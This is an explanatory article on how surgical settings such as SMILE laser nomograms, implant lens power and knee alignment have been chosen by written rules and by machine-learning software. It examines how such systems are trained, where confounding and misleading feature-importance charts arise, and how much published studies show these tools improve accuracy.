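# Clinician Oversight of Data-Driven Surgical Settings: Responsibility, Override, Incorrect Use and Bias

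## What are surgical settings, and how did written rules choose them?

A surgical setting is a number or option that a surgeon chooses for one operation, such as how much correction a laser will apply to an eye, how strong an implanted lens should be, or what size of artificial knee to fit and how deep to cut the bone for it. Surgeons choose most of these settings before the operation, from measurements of the patient, and many are hard to undo. For decades the settings came from written rules, such as a printed table, a short formula or a convention of cutting every knee at the same angle. Software fitted to past cases now recommends many of them. A clinician still has to accept the recommendation or override it by using a different setting. Clinician oversight means making that decision well and taking responsibility for it.

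The older written rules matter to clinician oversight because anyone could read them and redo the arithmetic. Laser eye surgery has the best record of how surgeons built and used these rules.

### The numbers in a prescription

Eye clinics measure focusing error in dioptres (D), the unit of lens power. A lens's power in dioptres is one divided by its focal length in metres. A short-sighted eye focuses light in front of the retina and needs a minus lens. Without glasses, a person with an error of −6.00 D sees clearly only to about 17 cm, a sixth of a metre.

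Many eyes also have astigmatism, meaning they focus more strongly along one direction than along the direction at right angles to it. A full prescription therefore has three numbers: the sphere, which is the general focus; the cylinder, which is the amount of astigmatism; and the axis, which is the astigmatism's direction in degrees. An eye might have a sphere of −2.50 D and a cylinder of −1.50 D at 63 degrees. For many calculations, surgeons combine sphere and cylinder into the spherical equivalent, which is the sphere plus half the cylinder, or −3.25 D for this eye. They commonly count an eye that ends up within 0.50 D of its target as a good result.

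The main example here is SMILE, short for small-incision lenticule extraction. A laser firing very short pulses cuts a thin disc of tissue inside the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and the surgeon removes it through a small incision. This flattens the cornea, so it bends light less. The US Food and Drug Administration describes the reshaping as permanent. Recent papers also call the operation keratorefractive lenticule extraction, or KLEx.

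### Why surgeons do not simply enter the prescription

For a −6.00 D eye, surgeons often enter a value other than −6.00 D into the laser. Arba Mosquera, de Ortueta and Verma (2018) explain in *The art of nomograms* that results depend on small differences among lasers, surgeons, operating rooms and patient populations, so the same entry can produce different corrections in different clinics. A surgeon who reviews past cases may find a consistent overcorrection or undercorrection and adjust for it. In laser eye surgery, the rule for that adjustment is called a nomogram.

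According to *Refractive Practices EXCEL*, a trade-press article in Ophthalmology Management, the earliest written rules were simple tables for radial keratotomy, an older operation that flattened the cornea with spoke-like cuts. The surgeon found the desired correction down the left of the table and the patient's age across the top, then read off the number and length of the incisions.

For lasers, the surgeon usually plots the correction achieved in past eyes against the correction attempted and fits a straight line. If attempting *x* dioptres has produced *y*, then a patient who needs *y* should be planned at *x*. Arba Mosquera and colleagues built seven such rules from the same 150 eyes, all treated with one model of laser, varying only how they handled the astigmatism. For the −2.50 D eye described above, the seven rules differed trivially, giving spheres between −2.73 D and −2.79 D.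 For an eye with 6 D of astigmatism, they differed by about 0.4 D.

The team then estimated how each rule would have changed the original patients' results. All seven would have moved the average remaining error from −0.08 D to zero, but the standard deviation between eyes would have barely changed, from 0.36 D to about 0.35 D. A rule of this kind can remove an error that every eye shares, but it does little about errors that vary between patients. Some of that variation comes from the prescription itself, which clinics record in steps of 0.25 D. Arba Mosquera and colleagues put the uncertainty of the measurement at about 0.6 D, at 95% confidence.

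### A rule worked through

*VISULYZE-assisted nomogram optimization enhances astigmatism correction accuracy* (2026) notes that no standard nomogram exists for SMILE. The settings entered for the first treatment need to be accurate, especially because a second treatment is awkward. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *A Nomogram to Improve Predictability of Small-Incision Lenticule Extraction Surgery* that surgeons had no formally established way to add to a SMILE correction.

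Their own rule came from one surgeon's operations at a Beijing hospital in 2014. In 195 eyes treated without the rule, 70.25% were within 0.50 D of target after three months, and the average error was −0.34 D. The team tested whether age, corneal power, corneal thickness or the preoperative spherical equivalent predicted the error. Only the spherical equivalent did. The abstract gives the resulting rule:

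error = 0.259 + 0.113 × preoperative spherical equivalent

adjusted target = target − error

A negative error here means the operation overcorrected, removing more short sight than the surgeon asked for. For a −6.00 D eye, the predicted error is 0.259 − 0.678, or about −0.42 D. Subtracting this from −6.00 D gives −5.58 D, so the surgeon enters less than the measured prescription. A surgeon who mistook −0.42 D for short sight left behind would enter −6.42 D and, if the rule is right, roughly double the overcorrection.

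Liang and colleagues then applied the rule to 46 eyes of 26 patients. Their abstract reports that 86.21% finished within 0.50 D, compared with 70.25% without the rule. The body of the paper gives 38 of 46 eyes, or 82.61%, which is the figure to use because no whole number of eyes out of 46 comes to 86.21%. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the gain in eyes within 0.50 D could be due to chance, although the team's own comparison of the errors in the two groups gave a p-value of 0.026.

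The coefficient has a similar problem, because the paper's abstract gives 0.113 and its regression table gives 0.133. A fitted line passes through the averages of its data, so those averages can show which value is right. For the average eye in the first group, which measured −4.53 D, the rule predicts an error of −0.34 D with 0.133 and −0.25 D with 0.113. The team observed an average error of −0.34 D, so 0.133 is very probably right, and the −6.00 D eye should be planned at −5.46 D. Using 0.113 changes that plan by only 0.12 D, but *Comparative Validation of a VISULYZE-Based Nomogram* (2026) repeats both the 0.113 and the 86%.

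If the rule lowers the correction, the second group's laser entries should be closer to the measured prescriptions than the first group's, or below them. But in the baseline table, the average attempted correction exceeded the average prescription by more in the second group (0.55 D) than in the first (0.31 D). The surgeon may have started from a target that already included a margin, or the table may list something other than the final entry. The published numbers do not explain the discrepancy, so the improvement is fairly weak evidence for the rule itself.

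### The same eye in three clinics

Other SMILE surgeons adjust in the opposite direction. At a Chinese university hospital, Wu, Yin and colleagues added 10% to the sphere, which turns −6.00 D into −6.60 D (*Investigation of predictability and influence factors of the achieved lenticule thickness*, 2020). *Comparison of Refractive Outcomes Between Small Lenticule Extraction Using a 500 KHz* (Kim, Eom and colleagues, 2025) includes the full table from a clinic in Seoul. The table adds 1.10 D to spheres between −5.00 and −6.00 D and 1.15 D to those between −6.00 and −7.00 D, so an eye at exactly −6.00 D falls in both bands. Patients aged 18 to 20 get another 0.10 D, those aged 35 to 40 get 0.10 D less, and those over 40 get 0.20 D less.

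For a 25-year-old with −6.00 D and no astigmatism, the planned correction would therefore be −5.58 D under the Beijing rule as printed and −7.10 D or a little more under the Seoul rule. If the Beijing target did include a margin, the true gap is smaller than the apparent 1.5 D. Even so, nobody could safely use one clinic's rule at another. The Seoul team describe their rule as the product of their own clinical experience and use it nowhere else.

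A new machine can have a similar effect within one clinic. When the Seoul surgeon used the old table with a newer laser from the same manufacturer, the remaining short sight averaged 0.09 D, compared with 0.21 D on the older model. The change was harmless in this case, even welcome, but it came from the laser, so a reader could not have found its cause in the table.

### Lens implants and knees

Cataract surgeons replace the eye's clouded natural lens with an artificial one, and the setting they must choose is the new lens's power. The wrong power can leave a patient with a large refractive error. The first patient to receive an implant, in 1949, was left with a sphere of −18.0 D and a cylinder of −6.0 D, according to *Innovations in Intraocular Lens Power Calculation* (2025).

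The classical answer was the SRK formula, named after Sanders, Retzlaff and Kraff, who derived it by regression on the results of earlier operations. *Prediction error and accuracy of intraocular lens power calculation in pediatric patient* sets it out:

P = A − 2.5L − 0.9K

P is the lens power that should leave the eye needing no glasses for distance. L is the length of the eye in millimetres, K is the average power of the cornea in dioptres, and A is a constant for the particular model of implant. With an A of 118, an eye 23.5 mm long and a cornea of 44 D, the formula gives 118 − 58.75 − 39.6 = 19.65 D. An error of one millimetre in measuring the eye's length changes the calculated power by 2.5 D.

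*Research on refractive power calculation formula of intraocular lens* (2026) explains that the original SRK formula was weak because it assumed a fixed depth for the new lens in the eye. A revised version, SRK II, addressed this by changing the constant A in steps, adding 1 for eyes between 21 and 22 mm long, 2 for those between 20 and 21 mm, and so on. As a result, eyes of nearly identical length, such as 21.99 mm and 22.00 mm, get lenses about one dioptre apart. *Evaluation of the Cataract Surgery 2018 Survey* reports that between 55% and 80% of eyes came within 0.50 D of target with the early formulas. Later formulas use more measurements, and some use machine learning.

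Knee replacement involves many more settings. *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues, 2022) counts 14, seven for the thigh-bone implant and seven for the shin-bone implant. Each set of seven consists of the implant's size, three angles and three measures of position or cutting depth. The traditional rule, mechanical alignment, fixes several of these settings at once. *Total Knee Arthroplasty and the Evolution of Coronal Alignment* (2025) traces the rule to the surgeons Insall and Ranawat in the 1970s. To spread the load evenly across the implant, they cut each bone at right angles to its mechanical axis, the line joining the centres of the joints at its two ends.

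In practice this became a set of constants. *Alignment options and robotics in total knee arthroplasty* (Aflatooni, Wininger and colleagues, 2023) describes surgeons making the same cuts in every knee, with the thigh-bone cut typically angled 5 or 6 degrees from the shaft. This suits most people, who fall between 5 and 7 degrees, but shorter patients may need more than 6 degrees and taller ones 5 or less. Constants also differ between surgeons. The backward slope of the shin-bone cut is 5 degrees for every mechanically aligned knee in *Two-year functional outcomes of kinematic versus mechanical alignment* (2026), but 7 degrees in *Radiological and Clinical Evaluation of the Ipsilateral Ankle* (2026). The implants were of different types, which may account for some of the gap.

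Manufacturers carried this way of working into software. They make a three-dimensional model of the knee from a scan, and a fixed algorithm applies fixed surgical preferences to it. This produces a default plan, which the surgeon sees first and often changes. A laser eye surgeon can measure the eye three months after surgery and learn how far the setting missed, but knee surgeons have no agreed target to check against because, as Lambrechts and colleagues note, the evidence on which alignment is best for patients in the long run is inconclusive.

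### What a written rule lets an overseer do

A reader with a calculator and the published paper can find the impossible percentage and the doubtful coefficient in the Beijing study without seeing any patient records. Doing the same arithmetic before an operation exposes a mistyped entry or a reversed sign. A written rule also has a known author, so a surgeon who doubts the Seoul table can ask the clinic that wrote it why it changes at 35.

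The Beijing formula has one input, but Liang and colleagues list others that might matter, including the length of the eye and the diameter of the disc. They cite one earlier SMILE study in which age, sex and corneal power affected the error, and another in which none of these did. A formula fitted to one surgeon's cases also reflects that surgeon's habits. The team attributed some of the overcorrection to inexperienced surgeons, who prefer to err on that side, and a rule fitted to such a habit will become inaccurate once the habit fades. This is why Arba Mosquera and colleagues insist on constant updating. They also cite a comparison in which a surgeon's intuitive adjustments gave less variable results than four systematic rules, so the rules evidently left out some of what experienced surgeons knew.

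Attempts to use machine learning to choose surgical settings date back to at least the 1990s. *Nomogram generation for keratomileusis* (1996) introduced surgeons to neural networks. In *Neural network computer program to determine photorefractive keratectomy nomograms*, Yang, Van Gelder and Pepose (1998) tested a commercial program called PRK/LASIK Brain for photorefractive keratectomy (PRK), which reshapes the surface of the cornea with a laser. They trained it on 44 patients' characteristics, eye measurements, surgical settings and one-year results, and compared its recommendations with the standard nomogram.

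The overall pattern was similar, but the recommendations for individual patients differed. Some of those patients had already come within 0.25 D of perfect focus under the standard rule, so the program's recommendations would have changed settings that had worked. The program's output also depended on the order in which the researchers had entered the cases, which is unrelated to any patient's eye. Yang and colleagues concluded that 44 patients were too few to train the program, and that it might need more cases or a different learning algorithm.

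## What does a data-driven system learn when it replaces the rule?

A written nomogram corrects for how far past operations missed the intended result. Software fitted to past cases may not make this correction, because its builders choose what it is trained to reproduce, known as the training target. Two programs that use the same records and algorithm can recommend different settings for the same eye if one was trained to reproduce the settings surgeons entered and the other to reproduce patients' outcomes.

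In the formulas below, x is a patient's measurements, s is the setting the surgeon used, and y is the focusing error left after healing. A negative y means remaining short-sightedness. The Beijing formula uses the opposite sign convention.

**Imitation** fits a function f that reproduces the surgeons' settings:

choose f to minimise the sum of (s − f(x))² over all past cases

The result, y, appears nowhere in this formula.

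**Filtered imitation** uses the same sum but leaves out the cases that turned out badly:

choose f to minimise the sum of (s − f(x))² over past cases with y between −0.50 and +0.50 D

**Outcome prediction** takes two steps. The software fits a function m that predicts the result from the measurements and the setting together, then tries out settings on the new patient:

choose m to minimise the sum of (y − m(x, s))² over all past cases

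recommend the s for which m(x, s) is closest to the target

Suppose a surgeon plans to enter −6.60 D for a −6.00 D eye and the software recommends −6.35 D. If the software was trained to imitate surgeons, the disagreement means only that the surgeons in its training data usually entered about a quarter of a dioptre less for similar eyes. If it was trained to predict outcomes, the disagreement means it predicts that −6.60 D will miss the refractive target, and it can show by how much. The surgeon sees the same two numbers in either case, so they have to know what the software was trained to do before deciding how much weight to give the disagreement.

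### Copying every case

The fullest published example of imitation in laser eye surgery comes from the B&VIIT Eye Center in Seoul. Park, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-based nomogram for small-incision lenticule extraction*, collected records of SMILE operations that two surgeons performed between 2014 and 2018, one on 2,108 eyes and the other on 1,059, and used 3,034 of these eyes. Each record held the patient's age and sex, which eye it was, which surgeon operated, and 28 measurements. The team selected the 28 from an initial 46 by grouping measurements that tended to rise and fall together and keeping one from each group.

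The software had to reproduce the sphere, cylinder and axis that the surgeons had chosen, which Park and colleagues call the "ground truth". They compared five algorithms: linear regression, a single decision tree, two methods that combine many trees (AdaBoost and XGBoost), and a neural network. They split the eyes at random into five groups, trained the algorithms on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

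AdaBoost came closest to the surgeons' values, with a root-mean-square error of 0.138 D for sphere, 0.117 D for cylinder and 5.2 degrees for axis. Its sphere was within 0.25 D of the surgeon's in 96.9% of eyes but matched exactly in only 23.6%. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Laser-Assisted Refractive Surgery* (Curcă, Macovei and colleagues, 2026) misprints the 0.969 as 0.696, which would put about 30% of eyes outside the 0.25 D range instead of about 3%.

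All these figures measure how far the software's recommendations were from the surgeon's choices. If a surgeon overcorrected an eye by a full dioptre and the software recommended the same entry, the software scored perfectly on that eye. The team excluded some poor results, but the published cut-off is uncorrected vision of +0.9 or better on the logMAR scale, where lower numbers mean sharper sight. That would admit eyes that see only about 20/160. If the team meant 0.9 on the decimal scale, which is close to normal vision, the cut-off was much stricter and the study is slightly closer to filtered imitation. Either way, the effect was small, because all the exclusions together removed only 133 eyes.

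The test may also have been somewhat easy. Park and colleagues describe no step to keep a patient's two eyes in the same group, so the software could have trained on a patient's right eye and been tested on the left. Linear regression had a similar root-mean-square error to AdaBoost for sphere and cylinder but agreed closely with the surgeons much less often, probably partly because surgeons enter values in steps. A deep tree can return a value that some surgeon entered, whereas a fitted line returns something between steps, like −6.37 D.

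The surgeon's identity was the second most important input for sphere and cylinder, after the prescription, so the software would give the same eye different settings depending on which of the two surgeons was going to operate. That may be right if their techniques remove slightly different amounts of tissue and each had learned to compensate, but it may also be habit. Because the software imitates the surgeons' choices, it reproduces the difference in either case and cannot distinguish compensation from habit. It also cannot recommend settings for a third surgeon who joins the clinic.

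No patient in the study had an operation planned by the software. Park and colleagues acknowledge this but expect good clinical results because an earlier trial went well. However, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Applying Machine Learning Techniques in Nomogram Prediction and Analysis for SMILE Treatment*, trained the system used in that trial on 865 "ideal" cases from one surgeon. That system learned to imitate only selected cases, so its results are weak evidence of how a system that imitated every case would perform.

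When a surgeon disagrees with a system that imitates past practice, the disagreement is best read as a sign that the surgeon's choice is unusual. This can help catch errors, since a mistyped digit or a reversed sign is also unusual, and Park and colleagues hoped their software would help prevent mistakes. But if a clinic has undercorrected for years, the one surgeon who notices and adjusts will disagree with the software on nearly every patient.

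Imitation is also used outside surgery. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) applies it to children on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, and defines the task as finding a treatment plan that "imitates clinician behavior". The hospital's records did not show when clinicians made adjustments, so the team had to infer the times. If a child's arterial oxygen pressure rose from 50 to 100 mmHg, they assumed that someone had made an adjustment. With a surgical laser, by contrast, the software has a number that someone entered. Surgical planning software can also be built by imitation when nobody agrees on the best result. Lambrechts and colleagues trained their knee-planning software on plans that surgeons had corrected and approved.

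### How boosted trees arrive at a number

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether the sphere is beyond −5.00 D, the next whether surgeon A is operating, and the next whether the cornea is thinner than some value. Each branch ends in a group of similar past eyes, and the tree returns their average setting. To build the tree, the computer tries the available inputs and cut-off points, keeps the question that makes the settings within each group most alike, and repeats the search inside each group.

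A single tree is crude, so boosting builds many of them in sequence. AdaBoost works like this:

1. Build a tree on the past cases.
2. Find the cases it predicted badly and give them more weight.
3. Build another tree, which now has to do better on those cases.
4. Repeat many times, then combine the trees' answers, with the more accurate trees counting for more.

XGBoost instead uses gradient boosting, in which each new tree predicts the difference left by the earlier ones. For example, if a surgeon entered −6.60 D and the first tree predicts −6.40 D, the remaining difference is −0.20 D. If the second tree predicts −0.12 D of that, the total becomes −6.52 D and the third tree is trained on the remaining −0.08 D.

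When a system learns to imitate surgeons, the cases it predicts badly are those where a surgeon departed from the usual pattern. Some of those departures reflect good judgement about an unusual eye, and others are mistakes. AdaBoost gives these cases the most weight in training but cannot distinguish the good judgements from the mistakes.

### Copying only the successes

Removing the bad results looks like an easy repair. How much it repairs depends on why the results were bad.

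Suppose surgeons undercorrect slightly, so that the remaining errors follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.20 D and a standard deviation of 0.35 D. Keeping only the eyes within 0.50 D of target discards about 20% of eyes for too much remaining short sight and about 2% for the opposite error. The eyes that remain average about −0.10 D. The filter only halves the bias in the training cases, because most undercorrected eyes fall within 0.50 D of target.

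Even that overstates the gain, because the software learns from the settings of the kept eyes and does not use their results. Two eyes with the same measurements and the same entry can heal differently, and the filter keeps the one that happened to heal better. Suppose entries for identical eyes vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 D, and the rest of the variation comes from healing and measurement. Then the entries in the kept eyes are, on average, less than 0.01 D stronger than those in all eyes. A new patient treated at the learned setting would still finish at about −0.19 D.

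*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that the same problem arises in computer science. Systems that learn by copying actions that were followed by good results go wrong where chance affects those results. The paper proposes grouping cases in a way that carries no information about luck and judging each case by its group's average result. In surgery, that would mean judging an entry by the average outcome of all similar eyes with that entry.

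A common setting also supplies most of the successes simply because it is common. Suppose surgeons gave 900 of 1,000 similar eyes the usual setting and 80% did well, which makes 720 successes. The other 100 received a slightly stronger setting and 95% did well, which adds 95. Filtered imitation trains on these 815 successes, 88% of them at the usual setting, and recommends a setting close to the usual one, although the stronger setting worked more often. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) makes the general point. So when a surgeon disagrees with such a system, the disagreement shows that the planned setting is uncommon among the successes, but not how often it succeeds.

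In *Codeless Development of a Customized SMILE Nomogram Using a Large Language Model*, Jun, Ryu and Yoo (2025) later used filtered data from Park's clinic. With help from ChatGPT-4, they fitted linear formulas only to eyes whose sphere and cylinder were both within 0.50 D six months after surgery. In the 950 training eyes, the remaining sphere averaged +0.23 D, with a standard deviation of 0.24 D. If those figures describe the eyes before filtering, the same bell-curve calculation leaves an average of about +0.17 D, so the filter would remove only about a quarter of the offset. The surgeons may have wanted slightly far-sighted results, in which case there was no bias to remove.

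The test by Jun and colleagues shows how easily the training targets get mixed up. In the 318 test eyes, surgeons had entered an average sphere of −4.23 D and achieved a change of 3.99 D. The team compared the formula's entries with the change achieved and reported an average prediction error of about −0.25 D. Nearly all of that gap is the surgeons' own adjustment, which the formula had copied as intended, so an error of zero would have meant that it had failed to learn the adjustment.

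Their software also recommended the width of the optical zone, the part of the cornea that the treatment reshapes. It had learned the surgeons' tendency to widen the zone in large corneas and narrow it in very short-sighted eyes. The team attributed this tendency largely to preference. A filter based on leftover prescription cannot show whether that preference was good for patients' night vision.

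### Predicting the result of each setting

Surgeons want to know what will happen to a particular patient at a particular setting, and outcome prediction addresses that question directly. In *Optimizing Refractive Outcomes of SMILE*, Luft, Mohr and colleagues (2023) predicted the error an eye would be left with and corrected the plan to cancel it. In *Prediction of postoperative vault*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) similarly chose the size of an implantable collamer lens, a thin lens placed in front of the eye's own, by predicting the vault, the gap between the two lenses.

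When the surgeon and the software disagree, the clinic can now test the software's prediction. If it predicts that a setting of −6.60 D will leave the eye at +0.20 D, the clinic can check the result three months later. The surgeon can also compare the predicted miss with the software's usual error. If its predictions are typically off by 0.35 D, a predicted miss of 0.20 D is a weak reason to change the plan.

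When m(x, s) is fitted to past records, it estimates the average result among patients who received setting s, but a surgeon choosing a setting needs the average result if similar patients were all given it. The two averages differ whenever surgeons chose settings for reasons missing from the records, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose a surgeon enters −5.25 D for most −5.00 D eyes, and they heal to zero. In some patients the surgeon notices signs that the eye will drift back by 0.25 D, so enters −5.50 D, and these eyes also heal to zero. Nobody records the signs in the database, so the software has the same result for both settings and calculates that the extra 0.25 D has no effect. If it then recommends −5.50 D for an ordinary eye, the patient ends up far-sighted by about 0.25 D. The data are more misleading when the surgeon's unrecorded judgement is better.

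*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of this from medicine. A model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand predicts heart disease. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure tablets, it gives a five-year risk of 11%. If her entry is changed to say that she takes no tablets, the predicted risk falls to 8%. It would be a serious mistake to conclude that she should stop taking them. The prediction is probably lower because doctors had prescribed the tablets to people already at risk from earlier high blood pressure, and the model did not include that history.

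*From algorithms to action* (2022) mainly argues that an outcome model can be accurate in validation studies and still harm patients when doctors use it to change treatment, because its accuracy depended on the old treatment policy. A surgical system has the same problem once surgeons start following its recommendations. Copying clinicians instead would not avoid the problem of unrecorded patient variables, which *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health*, a 2025 review of research on hospital records, lists among the open problems for imitation as well.

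### One eye, one result

Even good records of the surgeon's reasons would not show how the same eye would have fared with different settings, because each eye has one operation and one result. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) gives an invented example in which the campus shop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has sold a hooded sweatshirt at either $20 or $28. Two analysts build demand models from the same sales data. Both models fit the data perfectly, but one makes $20 the best price and the other $28. The models differ only in what they assume would have sold at the price the shop did not charge that day, and no amount of past sales data can show which assumption is right.

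The problem gets worse when a setting can take any value along a scale, because past choices cluster. A clinic may have entered between −6.40 and −6.70 D for nearly all of its −6.00 D eyes. Its software can still predict the result of entering −6.00 D, but that prediction comes from the shape of the fitted curve. *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes a measure of this problem, the non-overlap ratio, for drug doses and similar treatments. For each dose, the ratio is the share of patients whose characteristics are such that the data do not support an estimate at that dose. Surgical software could report the same figure for each setting. Hill-RBF, a lens-power calculator, already gives a simpler "out of bounds" warning when an eye's measurements lie outside the range covered by the training data.

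When surgeons adjust their entries by judgement, the records contain varied entries, but some of the reasons for them are hidden. Having all surgeons follow one rule removes most of the hidden reasons, but also most of the variety. The eyes in Luft's study had surgery without a nomogram, so the study is close to the single-rule case, and its corrected plans rest on an assumption about how the eye responds to a changed entry. A trial that randomly assigned slightly different settings, within the range surgeons already use, would solve both problems, but van Geloven and colleagues note that trials tend to be small and to admit only selected patients.

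Outcome prediction can still be useful despite these problems. Optics helps a good deal, since one more dioptre of laser correction should remove roughly one more dioptre of short sight, and a lens formula can calculate what a different implant would have done in the same eye. Bertsimas and Kallus point out that a model can be wrong about cause and effect and still lead to a good decision, because only the value of the final choice matters. They tested this on real data about loan interest rates. In some settings, they could not show that the simple predictive method was worse than the best available choice. In others, it clearly lost money, and a method that accounted for how the rates had been chosen recovered 36% to 70% of the lost profit.

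### What a feature-importance display shows

Many systems come with a chart that ranks their inputs by importance. Park and colleagues ranked theirs by replacing one input at a time with random noise and measuring how much the software's error grew. The prescription was bound to rank first for sphere, cylinder and axis, as it did, because the setting is mostly the prescription with a small adjustment. It would be more revealing to train the software to predict only the adjustment and then rank the inputs.

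Another method, SHAP, explains a single recommendation by giving each input a share of the credit for moving the output up or down, usually drawn as red and blue arrows. Curcă and colleagues describe its use in a system that chooses between types of laser surgery, built and tested on the records of 18,480 patients. In two patients for whom the system chose SMILE, one of the inputs pushing towards that choice was the patient's own hope of having SMILE. A surgeon could mistake such a recommendation for independent medical support for SMILE, when it partly reflects the patient's request.

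These charts expose this kind of dependence well and show which measurements are worth checking. If corneal thickness has changed a recommendation by 0.30 D and the thickness reading looks odd, the surgeon should repeat the measurement before disputing the recommendation.

They are much less reliable as a guide to what matters in the eye. Inputs that carry overlapping information can stand in for one another, so a low rank may mean only that another input already supplied the same information. Jun and colleagues fitted their sphere formula with three tools. ChatGPT-4 used the direction of the astigmatism, while the statistics packages R and SPSS dropped it and used the amount of astigmatism in the prescription and in the cornea. Yet the recommendations from the ChatGPT-4 and SPSS formulas almost always agreed to within about 0.02 D. A surgeon comparing the lists of inputs would take them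 as conflicting evidence about how SMILE works.

A high rank, or the direction of an arrow, also does not show what would happen if someone changed the input. A model built from the records of more than 17 million adults in the UK linked current smoking with a lower risk of death from covid-19. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, and this probably hid part of smoking's harm. Its builders had warned against reading the result as cause and effect. According to van Geloven and colleagues, some policy-makers did so anyway, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield people at high risk.

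## Are data-driven settings more accurate than the rules they replace?

Data-driven settings have usually come closer to the target than the rules tested alongside them, but often by a small margin. Much of that margin may come from removing a constant offset, which a written rule can also do. The studies measure typical errors much better than the rare large errors that harm patients.

Researchers use "accuracy" for several measurements. Park and colleagues measured only agreement with surgeons' choices. Technical accuracy is how close a result, such as the prescription left after an eye heals, comes to its target. Patient benefit is whether people see or walk better, or need fewer repeat operations.

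### Two SMILE studies with different answers

In a prospective comparison at Tianjin Eye Hospital, Cui and colleagues treated one group of patients at settings from their model and another at settings chosen by surgeons. In the model group, 93% of eyes were within 0.50 D of target, compared with 83% in the surgeon group. The model group also had a higher efficacy index, which divides vision without glasses after surgery by best vision with glasses before it (1.48 against 1.30, a statistically significant difference). Safety was similar. Cui and colleagues called predictability "comparable" despite the ten-point gap, and found the model less predictable for strong short sight and astigmatism.

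Of the eyes treated with the model's settings, 7% missed the target by more than 0.50 D, compared with 17% of those treated with the surgeons' settings. But 4% of eyes in the model's group missed by more than 1.00 D, compared with 2% in the surgeons' group. The study covered 510 operations, so if the groups were equal in size, these larger errors occurred in about ten eyes in the model's group and five in the surgeons'. That difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, the efficacy index varied four times as much between eyes in the model's group as in the surgeons', which also suggests some unusual results.

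Part of the gain may have been possible without machine learning. The average error was −0.09 D with the model and −0.23 D with the surgeons. If the errors followed a bell curve, shifting all the surgeons' entries by that 0.14 D difference would have raised the share of their errors within 0.50 D from 83% to about 91%. Luft and colleagues also criticise the comparison because the surgeons' rule rested on personal experience and Cui's team did not disclose it. Without knowing the rule, readers cannot tell whether the model beat a good one or a poor one.

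Luft and colleagues compared machine learning with conventional statistics on the same records, which covered 1,342 eyes operated on by two surgeons. They fitted three models to 895 of the eyes and tested them on the other 447, keeping both eyes of each patient in the same group. The models were an ordinary linear regression, a neural network and a mixed model, which allows curved relationships and accounts for paired eyes.

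Without a nomogram, the surgeons had undercorrected by about 0.20 D on average, and 82% of the test eyes were within 0.50 D. The team calculated that this share would have risen to 83% with either the linear model or the neural network, and to 84% with the mixed model. One percentage point is four or five eyes. The neural network's typical error was 0.367 D, slightly larger than the linear model's 0.355 D and the mixed model's 0.348 D. For astigmatism, the share within 0.50 D would have risen from 90% to 93% with either conventional model and to 92% with the network.

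Machine learning did no better than conventional regression, and its gain over using no rule was small. That gain was also simulated, since no patient had surgery at the corrected settings. The 91% estimate for Tianjin may be too high, because removing a similar offset from the eyes in Luft's study helped only one or two in every hundred.

The neural network probably had little more to learn from the data. Adding the attempted correction to the mixed model cut its typical error from 0.410 D to 0.385 D, and adding all the other useful inputs cut it only to 0.375 D. Most of the relationships were nearly linear. Luft and colleagues concluded that better measurement of the prescription would help more than a better algorithm. Several of them had received fees from Carl Zeiss Meditec, which makes the laser they used.

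### Four tests of one maker's software

Carl Zeiss Meditec also makes VISULYZE, a program released in 2021 that builds a nomogram from a clinic's own results. *Refractive Predictability After Keratorefractive Lenticule Extraction Using a New Nomogram Creation Software* (Wan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested it in Chengdu, and *Utilising VISULYZE-Generated Nomograms and OcuLign Alignment Tools to Improve Keratorefractive Lenticule Extraction* (Siregar, Ardiani and Hutauruk, 2026) tested it in Jakarta. *VISULYZE-assisted nomogram optimization* reports results from Wuhan, and *Comparative Validation of a VISULYZE-Based Nomogram* covers very short-sighted patients in Nantong.

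| Study | Design | Eyes, VISULYZE v comparison | Comparison rule | Within 0.50 D, VISULYZE v comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | New patients, matched with past ones | 90 v 90 | Add 10% to the sphere | 98.9% v 85.6% |
| *VISULYZE-assisted nomogram optimization* | Retrospective | 99 v 107 | Add 10% to the sphere | 100% v 94.4% |
| *Comparative Validation* | Prospective, not randomised | 47 v 71 | A formula, adjusted by the surgeon | 89% v 89% |
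| Siregar and colleagues | Retrospective, successive periods | 425 v 378 | Practice before VISULYZE | 92.6% v 91.1% |

Each of the four studies took place at a single centre, and in all but the Jakarta study one surgeon did every operation. The Wuhan paper also cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which 97% of eyes came within 0.50 D with VISULYZE, compared with 81% without it.

*Comparative Validation* says that VISULYZE uses artificial intelligence and can calibrate a correction to 0.001 D, far finer than any clinic's measurement of the prescription. In Chengdu, after analysing 339 past eyes, the software produced a one-line linear regression:

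achieved correction = 0.9436 × attempted correction

To achieve 5.00 D, the surgeon therefore attempts 5.00 ÷ 0.9436, or 5.30 D. The old rule of adding 10% gives 5.50 D. The two rules differ by 0.20 D for this eye, and the groups' average results differed by almost as much. Patients treated under the old rule ended up 0.22 D far-sighted on average, and those treated under the new one 0.05 D. For this surgeon, the software's rule amounts to adding about 6% instead of 10%. The surgeon could have worked that out by plotting past results by hand, but many surgeons never do, so the software is still useful.

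In Wuhan, the same software recommended adding about 8.5%. It also added about 4% to the astigmatism correction, which the old rule did not change. This may explain why VISULYZE patients had less remaining astigmatism. Neither study shows that a data-driven rule is better than a written rule recently fitted to the same surgeon's cases. In the one study that made this comparison, Luft and colleagues concluded that machine learning could not outperform conventional nomograms. The Wuhan paper misreports them as finding predictability "comparable to or superior to" that of surgeons' own protocols.

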